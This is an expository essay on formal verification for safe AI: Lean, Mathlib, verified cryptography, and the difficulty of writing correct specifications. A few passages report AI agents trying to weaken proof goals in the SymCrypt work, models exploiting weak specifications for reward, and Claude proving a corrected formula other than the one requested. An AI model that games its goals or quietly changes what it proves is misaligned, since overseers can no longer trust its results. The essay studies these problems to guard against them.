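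The controller also needs a rule for when it may accelerate. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The car can gain 2 m/s each second and lose 5 m/s each second when braking. If it accelerates until the next decision, it covers 2.01 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 40.8 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 42.9 metres away. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover with a logic for such arguments. Doll and Shames object that it relies on outside software, including the algebra system Mathematica and SMT solvers, which users must then trust too. In their library, users have to trust only Lean's kernel and the definitions.

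The other group works on probabilistic model checking, in which a program computes the probability of an outcome in a finite random model. Suppose a machine in its normal state finishes its job and shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step, enters a warning state with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays normal. From the warning state it fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns to normal. Let p be the chance of eventual failure from the normal state and q the chance from the warning state. Then p = 0.8p + 0.1q and q = 0.95p + 0.05, which gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. Tools such as PRISM and Storm build and solve such systems with millions of equations.

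Unlike Ville's inequality, this method gives the exact probability, and the user only has to write the model and the question. But it needs an explicit finite model, and Delgrange argues that exploring every state takes too much computation to be practical for open-ended environments. Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each give 10²⁰ combinations. Delgrange would like language models to write small PRISM models during a task and revise them when the checker finds a fault. If this works, much routine modelling will not need mathematicians or program verifiers.

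These communities also developed the certificates. Giacobbe and colleagues trace them to Harold Kushner's work on random control systems in the 1960s and to methods for proving that programs terminate. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) cites work from both traditions and recent work that trains neural networks to find certificates. Researchers with this background can already do most of what the worked example required.

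Mathematicians can still point to mistakes in that literature. In 2023, Oswin So, Andrew Clark and Chuchu Fan showed that the almost-sure safety guarantees claimed for one family of random certificates do not hold. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites their result. Testing software would not have exposed this error, because it was in the theorem that people used to interpret the certificate. Formalizing the theorem probably would have, since whoever did it would have got stuck at the step that fails. This is a good reason to put the general theorems in a library, though only a few people need to do it.

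### Category theorists and Mathlib contributors

The third objection is that "mathematicians" covers two groups with little in common here. For example, nine of ARIA's 22 theory projects have titles about category theory or its diagrams, such as "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", and none of the 22 titles mentions Lean or Mathlib. Several project leaders come from verification instead, including Alessandro Abate, who works on the formal certification of AI agents; Radu Calinescu, whose project is about verifying random models; and Giacobbe, who works on supermartingale certificates.

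A category theorist in this programme looks for definitions that let many kinds of system combine in the same way. A Mathlib contributor also cares about definitions, but has to make Lean accept them and keep thousands of existing proofs working. The 2024 call asked applicants to state their problems precisely enough that someone could in principle encode them in Lean, but did not ask for the encoding. Many experts on string diagrams have never contributed code to Mathlib, and someone who has formalized a lot of number theory may know little about string diagrams.

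The groups have some contact. Degenne notes that measurable spaces and Markov kernels form a category, and Sam Staton's ARIA project studies probability through category theory. Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe for discussions, and Ammann's thesis cites their paper. ARIA seems to have expected that such contact would need help. Its call said no applicant had to know all the mathematics on the list. It also invited people who make teaching videos and expository articles to apply, as well as researchers, so that more engineers and scientists could learn to use the results.

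## The view that one community using Lean can do both

Supporters of a third view think the two groups mainly need a common language, and that Lean already provides one. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that one system can serve mathematicians and engineers because proving a theorem in algebra and proving a cryptographic library correct take the same kind of reasoning. He started Lean and admits in an interview, The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, that he is completely biased when he compares it with its rivals, but his argument comes from years of trying to verify software another way.

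### Why Lean began with software

Z3, the solver that de Moura began about 20 years ago, was good at finding bugs because engineers could ask it limited questions, such as whether any input leads to a crash within ten steps. Proving that a program has no bugs was harder. Users told him they knew the proof and asked why Z3 could not find it. They had almost no way to give Z3 what they knew, because a Z3 proof in effect has a single step, "solve". He designed Lean so that people could break a proof into steps as small as they liked and leave the easy ones to automation.

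Lean's first users were mathematicians, and they changed its design. De Moura had considered higher-order logic, a simpler foundation that Isabelle's users mostly use. The logician Jeremy Avigad persuaded him that serious mathematicians would want dependent type theory, in which a type can refer to values. For example, a record can hold two integers x and y and a proof that x is greater than y, so nobody can create one with x = 2 and y = 5. Programmers can use this feature to rule out corrupt data, and Mathlib uses it to define a group as a set, an operation and proofs of the group laws.

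De Moura's case for a single platform rests on four features:

- The kernel is a few thousand lines long, and independent versions in other languages can check its verdicts.
- Programs and proofs share one language, so a program written in Lean needs no translation before someone can reason about it.
- Anyone can add new tactics or even whole new notations without changing Lean itself.
- Mathlib supplies the mathematics.

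He also thinks Lean suits AI better than solvers do, because Lean shows the remaining goals after every step, while a solver reports only pass or fail. The vericoding benchmark doesn't support this, since its models did best in Dafny. But those were 2025 models that had been trained on little verified Lean code, and more recent work supports his view.

His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. Kim Morrison, who works at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude translate it into Lean, run zlib's tests on the result, and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The proof covers every file under one gibibyte at every compression level. *Why Lean?*, a set of personal notes on Lean projects, counts about 660 AI sessions over two months. Writing the decompressor took four sessions, and proving it correct took 25.

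A compressor that stored every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so only the tests show that the new program compresses like the old one. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

### Privacy noise that has to be exact

SampCert is the clearest example of why software may need a large mathematical library. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain mutation. Anyone who sees the figure before and after one patient joins can work out that patient's result. To protect against this, differential privacy adds random noise to the figure. In its strictest form, it ensures that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy.

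A common choice is discrete Laplace noise, in which each step away from zero multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is one half, the noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each. The hospital publishes 100 with probability 1/3 if the true count is 100, and 1/6 if it is 101. The ratio is 2, and no other output gives a larger ratio, because one person changes the count by only one.

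A program can produce this noise with coin tosses. It tosses a fair coin until tails comes up, counts the heads, and tosses once more to choose a sign. If the result is "minus zero", it starts again. Without that rule, 0 could come up in two ways and would have probability 1/2, while +1 would have probability 1/8. Publishing 100 would then be four times as likely with a true count of 100 as with 101, which is twice the permitted ratio. A correct proof about the Laplace distribution would not reveal this mistake.

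In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues prove the mathematics and verify the program in more than 12,000 lines of Lean. They wrote the samplers in SLang, a small language they built inside Lean. Its basic operations return a value, run one program after another, draw a random byte, and loop.

The loop is the hard part of reasoning about the program, because the number of tosses isn't known in advance. De Medeiros and colleagues cut the loop off after a given number of passes and track the probability of each output as that number grows. The probability of exactly two heads followed by tails is 1/8 once the cutoff allows three tosses, and it doesn't change when more are allowed. If they had rescaled the probabilities of the finished runs to add up to 1, this probability would have been 1/7 with three tosses and 2/15 with four, and it would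 have kept changing with each additional toss. They therefore leave the probabilities unscaled and prove only at the end that they add up to 1.

The second kind of noise, discrete Gaussian, needs much more mathematics. The crucial step is to prove that a bell curve's values at the whole numbers have the largest total when its peak is at a whole number. For a wide curve, shifting the peak changes the total only slightly, so rough estimates can't prove this. The Poisson summation formula rewrites the total as a sum of waves that depend on the shift. Every wave has a positive height and peaks at zero shift, so the total is largest there. Mathlib already contained the formula and the Fourier analysis behind it, and de Medeiros and colleagues know of no simple proof without them.

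Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in Clean Rooms, its service for analysing shared data, according to the June 2026 talk on Lean's website. The team produces the running code by translating SLang into Dafny and then Dafny into Python, which adds the translators to the trusted base. AWS has not deployed SampCert's larger programs for answering database queries, which would be harder to fit into its existing systems. The proofs also don't cover how long a sampler takes to run, which can itself leak information.

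### Turning Rust into Lean

De Medeiros and colleagues could design a language that was easy to reason about. Most software comes in languages designed for other purposes, and a translator has to bring it into Lean. Aeneas does this for Rust. Here is a function, simplified from the encryption standard ML-KEM, that replaces x with its remainder on division by Q = 3,329:

```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
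    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
}
```

Division is slow, so the code finds the quotient by multiplying x by R, which is 2³²/3,329 rounded up to 1,290,168, and dropping the last 32 bits. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671. The function only has to work for x below 2Q, or 6,658. If the programmer had rounded R down, the function would fail on only one of those inputs, 3,329, which it would leave unchanged instead of turning into 0, and a random test would probably miss that.

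Rust's ownership rules ensure that no other code can read or change x while `reduce` runs. Aeneas can therefore translate `reduce` into a Lean function that takes one number and returns another, with no mention of memory. Because the arithmetic in the original can overflow, each operation in the Lean version can fail. The theorem to prove is that, for every x below 2Q, the function succeeds and returns the remainder. One tactic steps through the code and leaves three facts about integers to prove, including that the subtraction never goes below zero. A second tactic proves all three.

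Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, use this method on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux. They verified about 16,700 lines of Rust, some already in use, such as the ML-KEM code, and some experimental. Only about 2,800 of the roughly 237,000 lines of Lean state the cryptographic standards and the assumed behaviour of processor instructions. People have to review those lines and the main theorem statements closely.

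AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. An early piece of ML-KEM took about six months to verify, but by September 2026 an agent could formalize, implement and verify an entire new algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The agents still sometimes tried to weaken the goals. Ho and colleagues rely heavily on `grind`, a Lean tactic that works much like an SMT solver, but they set it to stop quickly so that an agent or a person can supply the missing step.

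The proofs also exposed errors. In the code for FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme, one function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines the differences into a number d, which is 0 only if the lists match, then subtracts 1, shifts the result right and keeps the last eight bits. The code shifted by 8 places instead of 16. It gave the right answer for d from 1 to 256, but for d = 65,535 it returned 255, treating different lists as equal. The program could therefore return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the message.

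Parts of this work need Mathlib. Ho and colleagues proved that the fast multiplication algorithm in the ML-KEM standard computes the algebraic map that the standard describes, and that decryption fails as rarely as the standard claims.

They also had to prove that a loop always stops. The loop draws numbers from a stream of pseudo-random bytes and keeps those below 3,329 until it has 256 of them. In principle, a stream could supply unsuitable numbers forever. But the generator repeatedly applies a permutation to a finite set of states, so it must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group yields two acceptable zeros. Each cycle therefore supplies at least 86 numbers, and three cycles are enough. The cryptographers Barbosa and Schwabe found this argument, and an agent turned it into 1,400 lines of Lean in under an hour.

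### Protocols and permissions

Veil, a tool built on Lean, is for verifying distributed protocols, in which many computers have to agree even though messages may arrive late or never. For example, five computers might choose between A and B by majority vote, with each voting at most once and three votes needed to win. A and B can't both win, because any two groups of three among the five share a computer, which would have had to vote twice. The same reasoning works for any number of computers, provided that "each votes at most once" holds after every step. If a bug let computers change their votes, computers 1, 2 and 3 could elect A, and then 3 could switch to B and elect it with 4 and 5.

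Veil looks for such sequences of steps with a model checker, which explores the possible states. When the property holds, Veil can produce a full proof for any number of computers. Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built Veil without consulting Lean's developers. They used it to verify Rabia, a protocol in which computers reach agreement partly by chance, and found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification.

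A policy in Cedar, Amazon's permission language, is a list of rules that permit or forbid actions. A matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and Cedar denies any request that matches no rule. Amazon's engineers have proved in Lean that Cedar's formal model behaves this way. The proofs require careful case analysis but almost no advanced mathematics.

The Cedar team wrote its first model in Dafny and later replaced it with one in Lean. De Moura gives a likely reason in the interview. He says the Amazon colleague who coined the term "proof instability" for the brittleness of solver proofs moved to Lean and found her proofs much easier to maintain. He doesn't name the project, so the link to Cedar is an inference, and he gives no figures for how much time the move saved.

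### Who did the work

Teams whose members already knew how to verify programs did most of the work on these projects. SampCert had ten authors, eight at Amazon and two at New York University. Jean-Baptiste Tristan had written his doctorate on verified compilation under Xavier Leroy, Joseph Tassarotti works on logics for programs that use randomness, and Tancrède Lepoint is a cryptographer. On the SymCrypt team, Cédric Fournet, Jonathan Protzenko, Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and Aymeric Fromherz had earlier helped build EverCrypt, a cryptographic library verified in F\*. Michael Naehrig and Patrick Longa are cryptographers. Sergey's field is programming languages.

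None of these teams had to formalize Fourier analysis, because other people had already done it in Mathlib. They needed to find the right theorem and follow a published argument closely enough to apply it, which takes much less training than building that part of the library. Lean therefore let mathematicians contribute to software they may never have seen.

Morrison's experience, however, suggests that one person can move from one field to the other when AI does the routine work and the specification is short. She was a research mathematician and a leading Mathlib contributor before she ran the zlib experiment, in which Claude did most of the programming and proving. SymCrypt's standards and hardware assumptions needed expert review even with AI, so a team still seems safer for software of that kind.

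### Verified code outside Lean

Critics of this view point out that most verified systems software was verified with tools other than Lean. The proofs of seL4 are in Isabelle, those of CompCert in Rocq and those of HACL\* in F\*. Ho and colleagues list other examples from cryptography. Google's BoringSSL uses arithmetic verified in Rocq. Signal uses code from Formosa, a project based on the Jasmin language and the EasyCrypt prover, and Amazon's AWS-LC relies on HOL Light, Isabelle and other tools. An organisation that hired only Lean users would have trouble maintaining or extending any of these.

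Some of the older tools are also better at particular jobs. Formosa's ML-KEM code encrypts and decrypts shared keys two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's old C code, while SymCrypt's verified Rust is 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as that C code. Researchers can also prove that Jasmin programs resist timing attacks. De Moura's example of a bug that only a proof would catch is a timing leak in a rewritten security library, but the SymCrypt proofs do not cover timing. Microsoft checks for leaks with specialised tests instead.

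Supporters can reply that the field is changing quickly. HACL\* lags SymCrypt's new Rust code by over 40% on SHA-3, and agents are reducing the work of rewriting proofs in another system. De Moura expects people to rebuild the critical software stack in Lean layer by layer, but he also writes that the mission would succeed if something better than Lean replaced it. Supporters can also propose a less drastic approach, which is to connect the tools. In September 2026 Sergey built Vermilion, an experimental back end that turns Verus's verification conditions into Lean theorems. A person, a solver or an AI system can then prove them, with Mathlib's lemmas available. If such connections become dependable, a Verus expert could stay with Verus and ask a Lean expert for help with the hard conditions.

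### What the translators leave out

Aeneas handles only part of Rust. It has limited support for unsafe code and none for raw pointers, concurrency or data that a program can change through shared references. Programmers have to describe functions that use these features by hand, and the proofs depend on those descriptions being right. For example, SymCrypt has a function that wipes secrets from memory, and Ho and colleagues assume that it sets every element to zero.

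Cryptographic code mostly avoids such features, so it is a favourable test. An operating system needs them, and most of Rust's vulnerabilities occur in unsafe code. A Google team is building Anneal to bring unsafe Rust into Lean, using specifications that programmers write in comments. But developers can also mark operations as axioms, which again moves part of the problem into the trusted base. Verus and Iris have had better tools for this kind of code for years.

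Large programs are a further difficulty. The June 2026 talk concedes that generating verification conditions inside proof assistants has not scaled so far, in Lean or in Rocq. In Lean's usual framework, the time needed to prove a program grows faster than the program's length, so a proof that is quick for 100 commands may be impractical for 10,000. Lean's developers have written a new framework, SymM, in which the time for one test problem grew in proportion to its length, up to 1,000 steps. Velvet, a Dafny-like verifier inside Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny, but was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks after moving to SymM. These results are preliminary and come from Lean's own developers, but they suggest that the slowness was not inherent in proof assistants.

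### A shared library for computer science

Lean's software projects also share much less with each other than its mathematical ones do. *Why Lean?* describes three software projects. VCV-io contains about 155,000 lines of proofs about the security of cryptographic schemes and builds on Mathlib. Another, clean, verifies circuits for a kind of cryptographic proof, but an unverified converter passes the circuits to the program that uses them. The third, evm-asm, verifies Ethereum's instructions as machine code, and its developers wrote their own version of the Hoare triple with the frame rule built in. A proof in one project is hard to use in another, even though each project may be sound by itself.

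In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) accept this criticism. They write that the computer science formalized in Lean is "currently quite limited" and that existing formal models tend to be in isolated repositories. CSLib is their attempt to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Its steering committee consists of computer scientists, including de Moura and Clark Barrett, who has spent much of his career on SMT solvers.

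One part of CSLib will hold general concepts, such as bisimulation. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and they remain matched afterwards. For example, a light switch with two states, on and off, is bisimilar to a counter that turns a light on at odd numbers and off at even ones. The counter has infinitely many states, but each odd number can be paired with "on" and each even number with "off". Any result about the order in which the switch's light goes on and off then holds for the counter too. With a shared definition, people working on hardware, control systems or protocols could all use the proof that such results carry over.

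CSLib will also include standard algorithms with proofs of correctness and speed. An early example includes a proof that merge sort makes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons on a list of n items, or 24 for eight items. The count relies on the programmer marking each comparison by hand, so if someone forgot the marks, Lean would accept a proof that sorting takes no comparisons. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and plan stricter models for counting operations.

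The other part of the library is for everyday code. Barrett and colleagues want tools to translate languages such as Rust and C++ into Boole, an intermediate language that looks like pseudocode. Another tool turns each Boole program and its specification into theorems to prove in Lean. Dafny works in roughly the same way, but here the user can apply any Lean tactic or library lemma when automation fails. By February 2026 the team had only a prototype of the tool that generates theorems. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the first shared definitions and automation for the library as a whole.

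CSLib's contributors may find it harder than Mathlib's to agree on shared definitions. One definition of a limit serves almost every mathematician, while people who verify software need different models for Rust, C, x86 processors and unreliable networks, and have to update them when the languages and hardware change. But they can share some of the work. Ho and colleagues linked their ML-KEM proof to the specification of SHA-3, which ML-KEM uses, and then combined seven verified algorithms into a complete encryption system. They also intend to contribute their models of processor instructions to Aeneas for others to use.

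Signal Shot, a more demanding trial now under way, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code with Aeneas, Mathlib and CSLib. The partners are the messaging service Signal, the Lean non-profit and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Max Tegmark represents the project. The protocol's security argument and the verification of its Rust code would have to use the same definitions. De Moura thinks this kind of joint work should no longer need two communities.

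## The view that writing specifications is the scarce skill

If AI systems write most proofs, it matters less whether a programme hires Mathlib contributors, Verus users or people who know both fields. Someone still has to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Supporters of this view argue that few people do this well, and better provers will make the shortage worse because every proof needs a statement worth proving.

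### Proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026

The best evidence that AI can write long proofs comes from mathematics. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it published a Lean proof alongside the written one. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook (2026) compares the effort with a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's 166 pages would then need 166 × 800 = 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours.

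That is a ratio of about 7,800 to one, but the factor of 20 is a guess. If research pages were as easy as textbook pages, the ratio would be about 390. It also compares human labour with elapsed time, and Cook doesn't say how many machines were running. Libraries were also far better in 2026 than in 2005. Even so, a several-hundredfold reduction would change who needs to write proofs.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outsiders can check the Lean proofs by running Lean's checker, as the Lean non-profit did for the Riemann Hypothesis. But people still have to read each statement and every definition it depends on to check, for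 example, that the formal definition of a smooth solution is the one specialists use. For hundreds of results, that takes a lot of specialists' time.

Cook expects proofs about software to follow, because he thinks verifying a security policy or a financial contract is easier than formalizing research. The vericoding results support his view for short programs.

Two of his own experiments show what people still have to do. In one, he asked Claude to prove the formulas in a post about rotations, one of which had a misprinted subscript. Claude noticed that the formula disagreed with the post's Python code, decided that the code was right, and proved the corrected formula. The correction was right, but Claude had proved something other than what he asked for, and he had to know the subject to confirm the correction.

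In the other, Cook asked for a proof that fractions split into simpler ones, as in 7/6 = 1/2 + 2/3, where each denominator is a power of a single prime. The theorem was meant to cover every "principal ideal domain", a kind of number system with prime factorization. After 11 attempts, Claude's proof still had five gaps marked `sorry`. Nobody could have filled them all, because the statement is false for some of these systems. In the rational numbers, for example, every nonzero number divides every other, so there are no primes to use in denominators. The only possible sum is the empty one, which is 0, so 1 has no decomposition. The usual theorem avoids this by allowing an extra term with no denominator.

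### How a specification for sorting fails

A specification for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no pair in the wrong order. An AI system rewarded for each verified program may well exploit such a weak specification, as Tan's models learned to do.

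Adding conditions one at a time shows how easily a wrong program can slip through:

| What the specification requires of the output | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns the empty list |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| Ascending order, the same length, and the same set of values | Returns 1, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3 |
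| Ascending order, and a permutation of the input | None |

A permutation is a rearrangement, so each value must appear exactly as often as it did in the input. In Lean, the last row is:

`out.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ out.Perm inp`

The first half requires each element to be less than or equal to every later element. The second requires the output `out` to be a permutation of the input `inp`.

A specification can also demand too much. If the writer types `<` instead of `≤`, no program can succeed on 3, 1, 3, because no arrangement of those numbers is strictly increasing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 Proofs and Intuitions post by Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey, describes a third kind of mistake. Someone could specify that the output is whatever merge sort would produce. That is precise, but it commits the programmer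 to one algorithm instead of defining sorting.

Even the specification in the last row doesn't cover the order of ties or the running time. If a program sorts emails by date, two emails from the same day may appear in either order, though the user may want them to keep their original order. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one also satisfies the specification, and for 20 items it might have to try more than two billion billion.

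### How often specifications are wrong

Random testing can find weak specifications with little effort. A tool takes an input with a known correct output, generates other outputs, and checks whether any of them also satisfies the specification. For example, a specification for sorting that requires only ascending order would accept the wrong output 0, 5 for the input 3, 1, 2. Using random tests, Feng and Sergey found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak.

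Their group has built such tests into LeetProof, a system that turns a description of a task into a verified program (Feng, Kafle and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*). A language model first drafts a specification and about ten test cases. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, a model reviews it for common mistakes, and the system runs random tests on it. LeetProof then writes the program and the proof.

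Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found many more errors by a slower method. They audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a reference specification written by a person. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specification for each problem and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When an agent thought this was impossible, it had to explain why. The audit found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, while random testing had flagged 18. CLEVER's creators accepted all of the audit's findings.

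In 48 of the 80, the error was in how the writer used Lean. The commonest slip, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For sorting, it would look like this:

`∀ i, i + 1 < out.length ∧ out[i]! ≤ out[i+1]!`

The writer means that if positions i and i + 1 are both in the list, their elements are in order. With `∧` instead of `→`, the line requires every number i to be a position in the list. No list satisfies that, so no program can meet the specification.

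Misplaced or missing brackets caused another 12 errors. Someone might write "the output is sorted ∧ the input is not empty → the output is not empty" to mean that the output is always sorted, and that it is not empty when the input is not empty. Lean groups the first two parts together, so the statement means "if the output is sorted and the input is not empty, then the output is not empty". An unsorted output satisfies this specification because the "if" part is false.

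Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the wrong specification. The equivalence proofs could also miss faults. If no program can satisfy either of two specifications, the same programs satisfy both, so Lean will accept a proof that they are equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences. Two other problems were impossible because solving them would have meant settling an open conjecture. One was the Collatz conjecture, that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1.

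Benchmarks like CLEVER consist of short, self-contained functions. For *FVSpec* (2026), Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues instead collected 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects and tried to translate them automatically into Lean. They obtained specifications for 2,772 of the tests (25%), averaging more than three per translated test because they kept several attempts when none was clearly best. Programmers had already expressed these properties in working code, so turning a vague request into a specification is presumably even harder.

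### Checking a specification against what the user wants

A program can be checked against its specification, but only the user can confirm that the specification is right. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) treats this as the central problem of AI-written software. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears twice. A typical language model writes a program for the first interpretation without mentioning the second.

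Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, proposes that AI systems translate such requests into statements that a computer can check, with as much detail as the job needs. The least detailed are single tests, such as "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4". Next come conditions that the program checks while it runs, then full specifications in languages like Dafny. The most detailed are specifications in specialised languages, complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. 3DGen used AI agents to translate the prose standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and a verified tool turned the results into parsers.

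He also measures the quality of a specification without the program. A specification is sound for a set of tests if every correct output satisfies it. To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements two lists share. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output [2, 3] satisfies it, so the specification is sound on this test. But of the three altered outputs [], [2] and [2, 3, 4], it rules out only the last, because 4 is missing from the first list. Requiring also that every shared element appear in the result would rule out all three. Across the whole evaluation,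 the automatic measures found five labelling and copying errors that the human reviewers had missed.

Such measures still need correct outputs, which must come from the user. TiCoder, an earlier system from Lahiri's group, asks for them without requiring the user to write logic. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For the function above, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" eliminates every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that good tools can get useful specifications from people who have never written one.

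### Systems that nobody has specified

For many systems, the user can't fully specify the correct behavior. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that applies formal methods for clients, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying GCC, a very large C compiler, would be expensive, but people know how to do it because they know what a correct compiler is. Verifying a web browser would be difficult because nobody can say formally what a browser should do. The essay claims that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are unusual in having clean specifications, and notes that verification has succeeded in exactly these areas.

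Its main example is the PDF document format, which has an official standard and many example files and working readers. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each a little differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois worked on a formal definition for several years with the PDF Association and funding from DARPA. The result matched neither what real readers do nor what the researchers thought readers should do.

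The essay also describes clients who answer a request for a specification with a two-slide presentation or a 7,000-page document. When Galois finds that the system doesn't match the document, the client often says that the difference doesn't matter or the system changed months ago. When asked whether a particular behaviour should be allowed, clients say they have never thought about it. The essay predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, we will quickly get verified compilers and microkernels, but progress will then stall because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

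Quinn Dougherty, in his newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, calls this the elicitation and validation problem and wants someone to fund an organisation to work on it. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, adds that a complete specification of a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the application. It also argues that programmers work out a specification in their heads as they code. If so, people who let a language model write the code skip much of that thinking and have to do it separately.

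These arguments apply most strongly to complete specifications. Rust's compiler guarantees that safe code has no memory errors even if nobody has specified what the program is for, and the HACMS quadcopter withstood its attackers though only a few of its properties had been proved. A provably safe AI system might likewise need only a limited list of forbidden outcomes. Choosing that list is still hard, because no proof will reveal that an item is missing.

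### ARIA's plans for human review

ARIA has made this kind of work a separate part of its tooling programme. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to understand and audit these carefully. ARIA has already chosen teams to build tools for this. Some would help stakeholders state goals that they hold only tacitly or disagree about. Others would show a reviewer edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, or identify which of an AI system's decisions need a person's attention. The aim is for a small team to steer and audit a much larger group of AI agents.

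Some specifications ARIA has in mind would be hard to review even with good tools. One kind limits how much a system may raise the probability of harm above what it would have been if the system had done nothing. Suppose that if its AI controller does nothing, a power grid has a 3% chance of a blackout on a stormy day and 0.2% on a calm one. A fixed limit of 1% might be impossible to meet in the storm and far too lax in calm weather. If the controller may instead add at most 0.1 percentage points, the limits become 3.1% and 0.3%, which seems more sensible. But someone has to define "doing nothing". For a self-driving car at full speed, it could mean holding the wheel still or handing control to the passenger, and a manoeuvre that satisfies the rule under one definition may break it under the other.

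Someone also has to choose the 0.1, and the people who bear the risk may disagree about it. ARIA funds separate research on how groups can deliberate about acceptable risk and combine their preferences fairly. Ammann says this needs expertise from across the social sciences, which Mathlib contributors and program verifiers usually lack.

### Proofs without readers

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read it, teach it, and use it in their own work. They saw no such process among people who verify programs, so they thought program verification was "bound to fail".

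In *Is truth futureproof?*, Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) discuss what people now want from machine-checked proofs. Some mainly want to convince others that a result holds. They care about what the statement means, what the trusted base contains and whether the proof uses any shortcuts, and they are happy for automation to do the rest. Others mainly want to explain a result, so they keep rewriting definitions and proofs until a reader can see why it is true. The same person may want both at different times.

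A kernel can replace the social process for checking the steps of a proof, but not for checking that its statement is the intended one, so the 1979 argument now applies mainly to specifications. Generations of mathematicians have discussed what the Riemann Hypothesis means. Mathlib's definition of a limit supports thousands of lemmas, and a mistake in it would have broken some of them. By contrast, perhaps three people, including the author, have read the specification of one company's payment software.

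People who verify programs do check some of each other's work. At the main programming-language conferences, reviewers run the software and proofs that accompany accepted papers. Martens and colleagues count 1,108 papers between 2018 and 2025 with such material, much of it presumably ordinary software. But the reviewers check it only once, and several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run without changes. The standards behind cryptographic software get far more scrutiny because many experts study them and try to break them. Scrutiny seems to increase with the number of people who depend on a specification, and much of the software that AI systems write will have few readers of any kind.

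### Which group is better prepared

Mathematicians test a definition by proving things about it. For example, they can prove that two lists are equal if both are in ascending order and both are permutations of the same whole numbers. Both lists must start with the smallest number, and the same argument applies to the rest after removing it from each. This theorem shows that the sorting specification allows exactly one output for each input.

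The proof of a unique output fails for the third specification in the table, because 1, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 3 both satisfy it for the input 3, 1, 3. It also fails for the emails, where two arrangements with the same dates are both allowed, so the question of ties comes up before anyone has written a program. Mathlib contributors test definitions this way almost by habit, since reviewers expect basic lemmas with every new definition. The test doesn't show whether the user wanted a sorted list at all.

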